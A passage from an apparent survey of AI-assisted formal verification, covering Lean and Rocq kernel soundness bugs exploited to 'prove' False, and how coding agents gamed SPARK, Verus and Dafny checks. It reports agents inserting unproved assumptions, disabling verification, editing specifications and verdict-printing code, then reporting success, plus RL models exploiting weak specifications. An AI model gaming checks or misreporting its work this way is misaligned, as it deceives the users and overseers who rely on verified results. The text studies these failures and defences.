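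On the CoqStoq sample, the general-purpose coding agents Claude Code and Codex had success rates similar to RAIN's, but RAIN cost 48.8% less than Claude Code and 17.3% less than Codex. RAIN's theorems and Baldur's come from different proof assistants, so their success rates do not measure progress exactly, but the improvement since 2023 is clearly large.

A file can pass the checker without containing a complete proof. Rocq accepts a file in which the command `Admitted` takes the place of a proof, and Lean has a similar placeholder, `sorry`, which produces only a warning. RAIN checks for skipped proofs and treats them as unfinished, since an agent that inserts assumptions would otherwise appear to succeed.

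Machines now write more proofs than people can read. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about packing spheres, took some 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), compiling it took a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Confidence in a proof of this size comes from the kernel, so a mistake in the kernel matters more than it did when people wrote and read the proofs.

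### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and nobody has found one that doesn't.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, the statement that can never be true, and reported the problem. Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour and released a corrected version the same day. This timeline comes from *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* by Leonardo de Moura (2026), Lean's creator and chief architect.

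Anything follows from False, just as any assertion followed from the candidate invariant "false" in the background section. Kumar's proof therefore needed no new fact about the Collatz procedure, and the same method could have "proved" the conjecture.

The flaw was in how Lean's kernel handled inductive types, which are data types defined by listing the ways to build their values. A list, for example, is either empty or an element followed by another list. Inductive types can have parameters, such as the type of a list's elements. A definition is nested if the new type appears inside another type, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles a nested definition by generating an auxiliary type.

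A parameter is phantom if none of the data inside a value refers to it. The kernel left phantom parameters out of the auxiliary type, so it did not type-check what the definition had supplied for them. An attacker could put an invalid expression there and make the kernel accept a proof of False. De Moura describes this as a programming mistake, not an error in Lean's underlying logic.

Ordinary Lean source code could not trigger the flaw, because the part of Lean that translates source code into terms did check these expressions. Kumar's proof bypassed this translator with metaprogramming, code that runs while Lean processes a file and can send definitions directly to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming. De Moura rejected this because the translator is "untrusted by design" and an attacker has other ways around it, so the kernel has to reject a bad definition wherever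 it comes from.

Kumar used the flaw to publicise his company, which relies on a different proof checker, according to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He was not trying to deceive mathematicians for long, and anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could find the trick.

### Why a second checker also accepted it

Lean can export a proof for an independent kernel to recheck. The main one, nanoda, was written separately in Rust, so it should not share the official kernel's bugs. It did check the expression that the official kernel skipped, but Kumar's repository also passed a week-old version of nanoda.

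That version of nanoda had an unrelated bug. It did not verify the type name in a projection, which is an expression that extracts one component from a structured value. The invalid expression in the "disproof" was such a projection. The official kernel never examined it, and nanoda examined it but wrongly accepted it. Jeremy Chen had independently reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda had a fix about a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report.

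A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same flaw as the official one because its code for inductive types was translated from the official kernel. Its developer, Mario Carneiro, was working on proving it correct, but the proof did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura expects that finishing that part of the proof would have exposed the flaw.

The "disproof" could also get past comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources. Comparator takes the theorem from a trusted file and runs the untrusted code in an isolated sandbox. It then exports the proof as plain data and has a kernel check it in a separate process. This prevents the untrusted code from changing the theorem or tampering with the kernel's memory, but it doesn't protect against a bug in the kernel itself, according to the Lean (2026) release notes for 28 July.

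Lean's developers first made the kernel check the skipped expressions, then made it reject definitions in which a parameter did not behave as a parameter. They also added the attack to a shared set of tests for Lean checkers. The online version of comparator now runs an up-to-date nanoda by default.

### Further flaws in Rocq and Lean

The Collatz case was part of a series. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 searched for soundness bugs with tips from experts and found seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. Four months later, Patrick Hulin found a proof of False in Lean with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean (2026) release notes for 22 July, the attack works only if hostile code runs in the same process as the kernel, so comparator blocks it.

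After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more flaws. It found several, and Lean's developers fixed them. The unsuccessful search in March was therefore weak evidence that Lean's kernel had no such flaws. The table gives five examples of flaws from the Lean (2026) notes for 10 and 21 August and de Moura's account.

| First release with the fix | Flaw in Lean | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
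|---|---|---|
| 28 July | The kernel skipped an expression in nested definitions | Yes, because of a different bug |
| 10 August | The kernel did not recognise some types as propositions | No |
| 21 August | The kernel treated "could not decide whether this is a proposition" as "no" | Yes |
| 21 August | The kernel's answer to an equality question could depend on earlier questions | No |
| 21 August | A memory counter could overflow on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory | No |

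The third flaw involved a safeguard that forbids certain operations on proofs, though Lean allows them on other data. The kernel skipped this safeguard when its test was inconclusive, which resembles the mistake of counting a timed-out Quokka query as a success. The developers believe lean4lean did not have this flaw.

The last flaw was in the runtime, the code that manages memory while Lean runs. Some older versions of an arithmetic library that Lean uses also gave wrong results in rare cases. A kernel's trusted base therefore includes software that its developers may not have written, and a correct proof-checking algorithm does not protect against errors in that software.

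In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits reported a flaw outside Lean's kernel in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The flaw involves a text-handling function with two versions, the logical definition used in proofs and the faster compiled code. For an extreme input, the definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire original text. Someone who could use both results in one proof could derive that an empty string equals a non-empty one and, from that contradiction, any statement.

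Lean normally keeps compiled code out of proofs, but the tactic `native_decide` accepts the answer that compiled code gives and records this as an extra axiom, a statement taken as true without proof. When Trail of Bits listed the axioms behind its "proof", the extra axiom appeared alongside Lean's three standard ones. Lean's editor marked the proof as correct, but a reader who knew to look for the extra axiom could see that the result depended on the compiler.

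Trail of Bits found the flaw while testing GPT-5.6 on code review. A developer proposed a fix for the memory error about 90 minutes after the report, and the Lean project adopted it after roughly three hours. Correcting the remaining disagreement between the two versions took five days.

### How repeated attempts magnify a small error rate

A checker that makes very few mistakes can still be unsafe if a model can submit enough attempts. Suppose it wrongly accepts one in every 10,000 attempts to prove a false statement, and the attempts are independent. The probability that it accepts at least one of n attempts is

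> 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

The chance of hitting the flaw is about 1% for 100 attempts, 10% for 1,000, 63% for 10,000 and more than 99% for 50,000. A person who submits a dozen mistaken proofs has about a 0.1% chance of hitting it, but a system that generates proofs all day will probably hit it.

Independent attempts are also an inefficient way to look for a flaw. Suppose an attack requires four correct choices, each from ten options. A random attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting all four right. If error messages show whether each choice is right before the searcher makes the next one, the searcher needs at most 40 attempts, and 22 on average. A searcher that can read the checker's source code, as anyone can with Lean, may need even fewer.

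Generate-and-check is sound whatever the model outputs, but only if the checker never accepts a false claim. If the kernel has a flaw, some outputs lead to false verdicts, and whether one turns up depends on the model. A weak model may never produce such an output, but a stronger one is more likely to, particularly if its training rewards every proof that the checker accepts.

Max and Thomas, the two participants in the LessWrong post, have bet $256 on whether such a proof will fool experts within a year. Max wins if an AI-generated proof passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it, and nobody finds the flaw for 48 hours. A misleading theorem statement would also count. Max expects this because training with rewards has repeatedly produced models that cheat, and companies have strong reasons to train on Lean proofs.

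Thomas also expects models to cheat but thinks experts would notice sooner. Lean has many ways to inspect a definition, and an attack that gets past the kernel may look wrong when inspected in another way. For example, Lean immediately reports an error if the invalid definition from the Collatz "disproof" is written as ordinary source code. He acknowledges that his argument is weaker for very large proofs, because a small trick is harder to find among millions of lines.

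So far there is little sign of models attacking Lean unprompted. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean's checkers, wrote in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, December 2026) that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. He would probably hear of most such cases, though he might not learn of one inside a company's training runs. Max suspects that OpenAI may have discovered some of its reported bugs that way. De Moura's account of a deliberate search with a cybersecurity model makes this less likely for the bugs it covers.

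### Second checkers, separate processes and fast repairs

If a second checker had the same error rate of 1 in 10,000 and its errors were unrelated to the first's, both would accept 1 false proof in 100 million. The chance that at least one of 10,000 false proofs got past both would fall from 63% to 0.01%. But if one in ten of the proofs that fooled the first checker also fooled the second, the chance would still be about 10%. Checkers can share mistakes because their developers copied code or misunderstood the same rule. Even if the mistakes are unrelated, a searcher with information about both can fool the two checkers by exploiting both mistakes in a single proof, as in the Collatz case.

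Storing complete proofs for independent checkers takes a lot of memory, and Paulson, who helped develop Isabelle, doubted that the checkers were worthwhile. Two days after Gopinathan's report, he wrote that he knew of no case in which one had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura's account, published two days later, weakens this objection because nanoda caught all of the additional flaws that Selsam had found by then. The flaw in nanoda's own test for propositions became known only later in August. Second checkers therefore catch real errors, but their agreement does not guarantee that a proof is correct.

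A separate process gives more limited protection, since it stopped Hulin's attack but not Kumar's. It is still necessary, because otherwise hostile code can interfere with the checker directly, without finding a mistake in its logic. Lean 4.35 simplified the procedure with `lake check`, which exports a project and checks it again in a sandbox. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a stricter option that runs four additional kernels, and also a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory.

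Fast repairs limit how long people can exploit a known flaw, but someone has to notice the flaw first, and three days passed between Kumar's publication and the report that led to the fix. Users also have to install the new version. The "disproof" passed a version of nanoda that was only a week out of date. A repair does not reveal which earlier proofs depended on the flaw, so users have to recheck important ones, but De Moura writes that the current method of checking with external kernels does not scale to developments with tens of millions of lines.

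Paulson's alternative is to put less into the kernel. Isabelle and related systems build inductive types and recursive functions from a few basic principles, so a mistake in that construction makes a proof fail rather than introducing a contradiction. Paulson acknowledges from experience that this takes much more work than adding the features to the kernel. The approach would have avoided the type of flaw behind the Collatz "disproof", though Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

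Breitner has since moved Lean partly in this direction with `lean-inductive-models`, a tool that reconstructs Lean's inductive types from a small fixed set and proves that the reconstructed types follow the expected rules. Lean's developers are also simplifying the logic that a kernel must implement.

### A checker with its own proof

The most ambitious response is to prove that a checker never accepts a false theorem. Breitner's checker, con-leche, has such a proof. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under his close supervision. The proof shows that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which means that sets can represent all its objects in a way that makes all its theorems true. No model makes False true, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False, provided set theory is consistent.

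This applies generate-and-check to the checker itself. Nobody has to trust Claude's judgement about whether con-leche is correct, but somebody has to read the statement of the correctness theorem and check that it means what it should. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, so a flaw in that kernel could in principle have caused it to accept a false correctness theorem. An accidental error in con-leche is unlikely to go undetected this way, because the proof would also have to trigger a flaw in the official kernel.

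The proof covers con-leche's algorithm but not the compiler and runtime that turn it into a working program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A user who runs both no longer depends on a single compiler and runtime. This would help with flaws like the overflowing memory counter, since the same mistake is unlikely to occur in both Lean's runtime and Rust's.

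The additional assurance does not make checking slower. De Moura reports that con-leche checks the 2.5 million lines of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds on eight threads. It executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. When Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, people used con-leche to check it.

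## The SPARK coding agents: when the model can edit what the verifier reads

Most of the tools described so far let the model fill in only a fixed part of the program, such as a loop invariant. A coding agent directly edits the files that contain the code, its specification and instructions to the verifier. It can therefore get a "proved" result by changing what has to be proved, even if the verifier has no bugs. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how this happened while AI agents were writing security software in SPARK.

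### What the agents built

SPARK is a subset of the programming language Ada, designed for highly reliable software. Its verifier, GNATprove, turns code and contracts into proof obligations and passes them to SMT solvers. Philipp used OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and later Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. The agents wrote tests, contracts and code, ran GNATprove, and used its error messages to fix failures. A human supervisor gave general directions and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs.

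| Software | What the proofs establish | Proof obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | correct results for SHA-2, SHA-3, AES and X25519; no run-time errors for the rest | 34,820 |
| IKEv2, which sets up VPN connections | no run-time errors | 2,039 |
| TLS 1.3, which encrypts web traffic, and a client for the chat network Matrix | no run-time errors | 3,496 |
| Certificate authority for X.509 certificates | correct parsing; no run-time errors in the code that handles signatures | 2,696 |
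| SSH transport, for remote logins | no run-time errors | 1,190 |
| Hash map, a data structure for looking up values | correct results | 5,039 |

These add up to 49,280 obligations, all proved. Of these, 44,241 concern software the agents wrote, and the rest concern the hash map, which people wrote along with its contracts. The SMT solvers could not prove two facts about ML-KEM and AES, so the agent proved them in Isabelle.

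For most of this software, the proofs rule out only run-time errors, so an encryption routine that returned its input unchanged could pass the same checks.

Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less effort than comparable verification by hand. The estimate is based on one case, FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write a comparable implementation and prove it free of run-time errors. Supervising the agent took about six hours, which gives the factor of 40. Counting the time spent on review and on writing instructions for the agent lowers the factor to about 20. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative, and it does not cover proofs that the code computes correct results.

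### Faults that the proofs missed

Part of FrodoKEM encodes a message as a list of numbers. The agent's code always put two bits in each number, which is right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. GNATprove proved every obligation because none of them covered the number of bits. Known-answer tests, which compare the output with published correct values, exposed the mistake only when Philipp ran them for the larger versions.

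In SSH, both sides derive their encryption keys by hashing four values in a fixed order. The agent swapped two of them. All the proofs still succeeded. The handshake that opens a connection also succeeded, because it does not use the derived keys. The first encrypted packet then failed in an interoperability test against OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation. Two copies of the agent's program would have derived the same wrong keys and communicated without error.

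GNATprove does not examine timing, so Philipp added automatic tests of whether the running time depends on secret data. Human reviewers also compared the specifications with the published standards. Philipp says this review found defects but does not describe any of them, although human review did catch the agent cheating.

### How the agents bypassed the checks

While writing the first version of ML-KEM, another quantum-resistant scheme, the agent could not prove some proof obligations. It inserted `pragma Assume`, which makes GNATprove accept a fact without proof, and reported success. Philipp then banned this use of the statement in the agent's instructions. The agent stopped using it but later excluded code from verification in many places by setting `SPARK_Mode => Off`.

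*Challenging Agentic AI with SPARK using OpenUxAS* (2026), from AdaCore, the company that develops GNATprove, describes a third method. An agent translated part of a drone-control system from C++ into about a thousand lines of SPARK. When asked to prove the absence of run-time errors, the agent failed and "littered" the code with `pragma Annotate`, which marks a failed check as justified.

Some of the code could not have passed an honest proof because the agent had copied a C++ bug that could give the area seen by a drone's sensor a negative width. The failed proofs helped AdaCore find the bug, which a justification could have hidden. The agent later completed the proof by itself after receiving the first draft of a file with advice on SPARK proofs. Better guidance can therefore remove the reason for cheating, but it does not prevent cheating.

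The table shows what these methods would do to a false assertion. In the background loop, y ends at 20, but the assertion requires it to be 21.

| Agent's edit | Result for the assertion | Trace in GNATprove's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Add `pragma Assume (Y = 21)` just before it | proved | none |
| Mark the failed check with `pragma Annotate` | justified | counted under "Justified" |
| Set `SPARK_Mode => Off` for this code | not analysed | fewer checks in total |
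| Change the assertion to y = 20 | proved | none |
| Start y at 1 instead of 0 | proved | none |

According to AdaCore's *How to View GNATprove Output*, the column "Justified" counts only checks marked with `pragma Annotate`. A check that succeeds because of an assumption counts as proved. GNATprove can warn about assumptions that are always false, but this option is off by default.

### What assumption statements are for

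Verification languages have such statements because some facts lie outside the program. AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team* gives the example of a counter that goes up with every clock tick. It would eventually overflow, but the device never runs long enough. No analysis of the code can establish this, so the programmer states it as an assumption and gives the reason.

Other verifiers have similar features. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) lists several for Verus, a verifier for Rust. `assume` adds a fact, `admit` accepts the current goal, and `external_body` accepts a function's postcondition without checking its code.

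All of them turn a proof obligation into an unchecked premise. That is legitimate if somebody has confirmed the premise in another way, but an agent that adds a premise because its proof failed has not confirmed it. GNATprove's manual requires a review of every justification, and NVIDIA's *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions* likewise makes peer review part of the company's process.

The premise may be true. In an example from *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026), a function must report whether every number in a list is below a limit. Its loop returns false at the first number that is too large. After the loop, the model assumed that all the numbers are below the limit, which is correct. But Verus would have accepted the same assumption even if the loop had mistakenly skipped the first number.

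### Why the verifier is still sound

None of the edits in the table makes GNATprove give a wrong answer about the files it reads. For example, no run satisfies the assumption y = 21, so the result "proved" is vacuous, as is a proof from Quokka's second query under a false assumption. Quokka's first query detects such assumptions, but GNATprove has no corresponding check.

The correctness argument for generate-and-check fails all the same, because it takes the program and the claim about it as fixed. When an agent can edit all the files, the guarantee shrinks to this:

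> For every set of files o, if the verifier accepts o, then the program in o has the property stated in o, under the assumptions in o.

The user wanted a particular property proved under approved assumptions. The agent can edit the files that state both, so the final claim is no longer independent of the model. To restore independence, something outside the agent's control has to hold the property and the permitted assumptions constant. If the agent's task is only to add a proof, the program has to be held constant too.

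### Protecting the property and the program

The simplest protection is to keep the property in a file that the agent cannot change. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes this approach in a later project where agents built verified checkers for solvers' answers. Once people and other agents have reviewed a specification, the system rejects edits to it from the agents implementing it. The reviewed specification can still be wrong, as the next section discusses.

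An agent can change what a property means without editing its text. For example, if the property requires a list to be sorted, the agent might import a file that defines every list as sorted. The Rocq checks in *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) therefore reject additional imports as well as changes to the theorem. Lean's comparator, described in the previous section, compares the theorem with the trusted version after Lean has interpreted the text, so it can also detect changes in meaning.

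If the agent may add only a proof, the comparison before and after its edit has to include the program code. *DafnyPro* (2026) describes a model that had to supply invariants for a loop whose counter b starts at a + 1. The model changed the starting value to a, then wrote an invariant requiring b to be at most n. This invariant would have failed in the original program, where b can start at n + 1. DafnyPro catches the change by comparing the code before and after the edit.

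### Banning or counting assumptions

A complete ban on assumptions is often impractical. In Philipp's SPARK project, the code that handles network connections needs `SPARK_Mode => Off`, so he relied on instructions and human review. Strelbytska and colleagues instead compare the agent's file with the original and reject any new assumption. Counting assumptions would be weaker, because the agent could replace a harmless assumption with a false one without changing the total.

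A text search can also miss a disguised assumption. Strelbytska and colleagues check for tricks such as importing `admit` under the name `shh` and hiding `assume(false)` inside a macro, a piece of code that expands into other code.

The list of axioms that proof assistants provide, mentioned in the previous section, is more reliable because disguised names do not affect it. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the list also shows when a lemma that the theorem uses contains a `sorry`, even though Lean's editor marks the theorem itself as proved.

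In his later project, Philipp requires a manifest that lists every assumption and other unverified component, with a reason for each. A separate tool compares the assumptions in the code with the manifest and reports any differences. Reviewers can then see what they need to examine, though the assumptions may still be false.

### Running the final check outside the agent's reach

An agent may report success after checking an older version of the program or changing the script that runs the check, so its report is not evidence that the verifier accepted the program. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents have to write and prove entire Lean projects. The grader copies only the parts the agent may edit into a fresh copy of the original project and runs the check there.

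Strelbytska and colleagues also separate permissions by running the agent that writes proofs, the agent that reviews them and the programs that decide on acceptance under three different user accounts. The proof-writing agent can request acceptance but cannot grant it or alter the record of earlier checks.

Philipp tested the protections in his later project by planting defects. His verified checker rejected all five false certificates he tried, but the surrounding tools were much weaker.

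| Planted defect | Tried | Accepted before repairs | Accepted after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to a protected specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden assumption or similar bypass | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Test that checks nothing | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Change to the code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The repairs targeted these particular attacks, so the last column does not show that other attacks would fail. In an earlier trial, an agent told to attack the system changed the code that prints the verdict, then reported that it had created nothing. The protective tools also run under the agents' account, and Philipp acknowledges that an agent could deliberately disable them. Separate accounts, like those Strelbytska and colleagues use, would make this harder.

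### SLED-IFV: a design that limits what the model can change

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SLED-IFV*, apply several of these protections to hardware. Their tool checks that a chip does not reveal secret data through its visible behaviour. It analyses two copies of the design that receive the same public inputs but may contain different secrets. The property to prove is

> public output of copy 1 = public output of copy 2

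If this always holds, the public output does not depend on the secret. The proof is often slow because the solver has to consider both copies together. A language model therefore proposes one of two ways to make the proof easier, or both.

The first is to replace a complicated part of the design with a simple summary. Some encryption hardware, for instance, splits each secret number into two random pieces. The number 5 might become 3 and 6, which give 5 when combined with the bitwise operation XOR. The model may propose a law stating that a multiplier's output pieces always combine to the correct product. The solver then has to prove two things:

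1. The real multiplier obeys the law.
2. The whole design has the original property when a part that obeys the law, but is otherwise unrestricted, takes the multiplier's place.

These checks correspond to Quokka's two queries, so a false law fails the first and a law that is too weak fails the second. A proof about the simplified design also holds for the real one, because the replacement over-approximates the multiplier.

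The second way is to name internal signals, such as counters, that should be equal in both copies. The solver has to prove these equalities together with the original property, so the tool never assumes them.

The model also writes the files that set up these proofs, so it could change what is being proved. Before the solver runs, an ordinary program called the controller rejects files that add assumptions, alter the original property or edit anything outside the permitted area. Dai and colleagues conclude that a bad proposal can waste time but cannot lead to an accepted proof unless it passes the solver's checks.

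As a further safeguard, the tool runs two tests that should fail. The first replaces the proposed law with a deliberately false one. If the solver proves the false law, the set-up probably contains a contradiction. The second plants a leak in the design, which the solver has to find. In the experiments, the solver rejected every false law and found every planted leak.

These tests cannot replace the ban on new assumptions. Suppose the set-up considered only inputs of zero. The solver could still refute the false law "the output is always 7", but it would prove the real law only for zero. The model also writes the tests itself. Soundness therefore depends mainly on the controller, which is part of the trusted base, along with the solver and the original property.

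Dai and colleagues tested the tool on nine designs. The table shows the solver times for six of them.

| Design | Model's proposal | Original proof | Proof with the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier with split secrets | summary | 39.3 s | 0.84 s |
| Adder with split secrets | summary | 1,224 s | 2.03 s |
| PicoRV32 processor | equal signals | 212 s | 57.7 s |
| Variant of an HMAC circuit, used to authenticate messages | equal signals | 8,020 s | 26.0 s |
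| Ibex processor | equal signals | none within 12 hours | 55.8 s |
| Small cipher | both | none within 12 hours | 13.8 s |

The times don't include running the model, which took about 25 seconds per attempt and usually needed one to four attempts. A second attempt would cancel the time saved on the multiplier, but the model's running time hardly matters for the slowest proofs.

In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first proposed the wrong part of the design or the wrong signals in three of the nine cases. The tool rejected all three proposals, and the model corrected them after feedback from the failed checks.

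## Specifications written by a model: what the verifier cannot check

Preventing an agent from changing a specification does not help if the specification was wrong from the start. Language models now write many specifications, and whether a verifier can detect their mistakes depends on what the specification is for. Most mistakes in the specification of an internal function that other code relies on make the proof fail. But a mistake in specifying what the user wants from the whole program can go undetected, because the verifier has nothing to compare the specification with.

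### Contracts inside a program

Suppose a program computes the distance between two numbers by calling an internal function, `absolute(a - b)`. The function returns its argument n if n is at least 0 and −n otherwise. The top-level specification requires the distance to be at least 0. A model writes the contract for `absolute`. As in Preguss, the verifier must prove the postcondition from the function's body and the precondition at the call. It must also prove from the postcondition that the distance is at least 0.

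| Contract for `absolute` | Check of its body | Check of the caller |
|---|---|---|
| result ≥ 0 | passes | passes |
| result > 0 | fails for n = 0 | passes |
| result ≥ −5 | passes | fails: the distance might be −5 |
| result ≥ 0, provided that n ≥ 0 | passes | fails for a = 1, b = 3 |

Here the contract is the guess in an ordinary generate-and-check procedure. Each of the three bad contracts fails one of the checks, so none can lead to a false verdict about the distance.

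The verifier checks a postcondition against the function's body. Without the body, the postcondition would be an unchecked premise, like an assumption statement or the model's library labels in IRIS. The verifier checks a precondition only where other code in the program calls the function, so it never checks the precondition of a top-level function, which only the program's users call.

### Weak postconditions

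For a function that should sort a list of integers, a model might write the specification "the output is ordered". Every correct sorting function satisfies this, but so does a function that always returns an empty list, because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. The table shows wrong outputs that several specifications would accept for the input [3, 1, 2].

| Postcondition | Wrong output it accepts |
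|---|---|
| the output is ordered | [] |
| ordered, and as long as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| ordered, as long as the input, and every element occurs in the input | [1, 1, 1] |
| ordered, and a permutation of the input | none |

A permutation contains the same elements the same number of times, so only [1, 2, 3] meets the last specification. A verifier would correctly report that the empty-list function meets the first one.

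A small change to the task can require a new clause in the specification. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* gives a specification for a function that sorts only the elements at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on. The output must be a permutation of the input with the elements at those positions in order, and all other elements must stay where they were. Without the last clause, the specification would also allow [4, 2, 1, 5] for the input [5, 1, 2, 4], when the correct output is [4, 1, 2, 5].

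Some specifications are weak on purpose. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, formalised six bugs that developers had already fixed in Python libraries. One was in a function that lists derangements, which are rearrangements that leave no element in its original place. The function compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the input instead of the input itself, so for the input [1, 0] it accepted [1, 0], which leaves both elements in place.

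The specification requires every accepted candidate to be a derangement. Amrollahi and colleagues point out that a function that rejected all candidates would also satisfy it. They wanted only to distinguish the faulty code from the fixed code. A partial specification is useful as long as its readers know what it leaves out.

### Impossible preconditions

For a contract with precondition Pre and postcondition Post, the verifier has to prove

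> For every input x: Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x, f(x))

If no input satisfies Pre, this is vacuously true for every function f. Suppose a model writes a precondition that requires the list to be already sorted and its first element to be larger than its last. No list meets both conditions, so the verifier would accept any body, including one that returns an empty list.

A tool can catch a precondition that no input satisfies by using a solver to check that at least one such input exists. A precondition that is merely too narrow is harder to catch. If a sorting function's contract requires a list of at most one element, suitable inputs exist, and the function can correctly return them unchanged. If the function is internal, calls with longer lists would fail their precondition checks, but if it is top-level, somebody has to notice that the guarantee excludes almost every list.

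A postcondition that is too strong makes the proof fail, while a precondition that is too strong makes the proof easier. At the top level, the dangerous mistakes are therefore preconditions that are too strong and postconditions that are too weak.

### A model trained on weak specifications

Training a model on a verifier's verdicts rewards it for finding such mistakes. In the MIT thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (May 2026), Tan trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B to write verified Dafny programs. Each task contained an English description, a formal contract and an empty function body. The model wrote eight solutions per task, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely.

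A solution earned 1 point if Dafny verified it and 0.1 if it only compiled. It earned nothing if it changed the contract or used a known way to switch off verification, such as `assume false`. So Tan had already blocked the obvious versions of the cheating that occurred in the SPARK projects.

On 265 tasks kept out of training, the average score rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan reports this as a rise in verified reward from 2.2% to 58.1%, which is close to the share of verified programs but not the same, because programs that compile without verifying earn partial credit. The final share of verified programs was between 53.4%, if all the unverified programs compiled, and 58.1%, if none did. The starting score could mean that no program verified and 22% compiled.

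Tan then read the solutions that the training system had logged for five of the held-out tasks. The verified ones were often very short, and they soon stopped changing from one checkpoint to the next. In a task called Cowbell Packing, the only postcondition was that the result is at least 0, and the model's solution just returned 0. Dafny correctly accepted it, and the model had not changed the contract.

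In another task, the program had to compute the remaining area of a farm. The specification defined a helper function with the formula ab − a − b + 1 and required the result to equal the helper's value, and the model wrote a program that just called the helper. Tan counts both cases as specification hacking, but they differ for a user because only the cowbell program is wrong. The farm program gives the right answer, though it teaches the model little about writing algorithms.

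Five tasks are too few to estimate how much of the 58.1% came from weak specifications. Tan defines a stricter automatic measure, which counts a verified program as a success only if the contract is unchanged and verification is fully switched on. This measure would not provide that estimate either, because the cowbell program meets both conditions.

### Where the weak specifications came from

The tasks came from *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which collects 12,504 specifications for Dafny, Lean and Verus to test how well models write verified code. Language models wrote many of them, either from programming exercises in English and Python or by translating specifications from another verification language. A model also compared translations with their originals, partly to catch postconditions that had become trivial.

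Bursuc and colleagues inspected five random successful solutions for each language and source, and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. These percentages apply only to solved tasks, where weak specifications are probably more common than in the whole collection because they are easier to meet.

At least one of the tested models solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. On one set of tasks, Bursuc and colleagues also gave the models the English description, and success rates did not improve. This is not very surprising, because the verifier's score depends only on the formal specification, even though the description might lead a model to write a more faithful program.

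### Training after filtering

Tan responded by filtering the data. Claude Opus 4.5 rated all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the collection from 0 to 3 on how faithful the specification was to the description, how much of the solution it gave away, and how difficult the task was. Tan kept 1,149 tasks, including only 196 of the 677 from APPS, the source of the original training tasks.

With the same small model, the average score on held-out tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097 by the end of training. The earlier run had ended at 0.539. The difference shows that the first result greatly overstated the model's ability to write verified programs for well-specified tasks. It does not measure how much the model had been cheating, because the filter also removed easy tasks and Tan added tasks from other sources.

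A later run reached 31.1%, this time counting only verified programs. Tan used a larger model, Qwen3-30B, and allowed it up to four attempts, showing it Dafny's error messages between them. Changing the contract now carried a half-point penalty. In the logged runs on held-out tasks, 87 of the 90 successes came on the first attempt, so the chance to repair mistakes explains little of the improvement. The larger model may explain much of it, but Tan changed too many things at once to tell.

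The filter also relies on a model's judgement, so Claude can miss a weak postcondition just as the model that wrote it did. Further training would then reward any solution that exploits the weakness.

### Testing specifications with buggy programs

Researchers have looked for measures that do not depend on somebody reading every specification. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, proposed two. They call the task nl2postcond: a model reads the description of a function and writes a postcondition for it. The postcondition counts as correct if a trusted reference program satisfies it on every test. The postcondition "true" always passes, so they also measure what share of buggy programs it catches:

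> score = number of buggy programs that violate the postcondition on some test ÷ number of buggy programs

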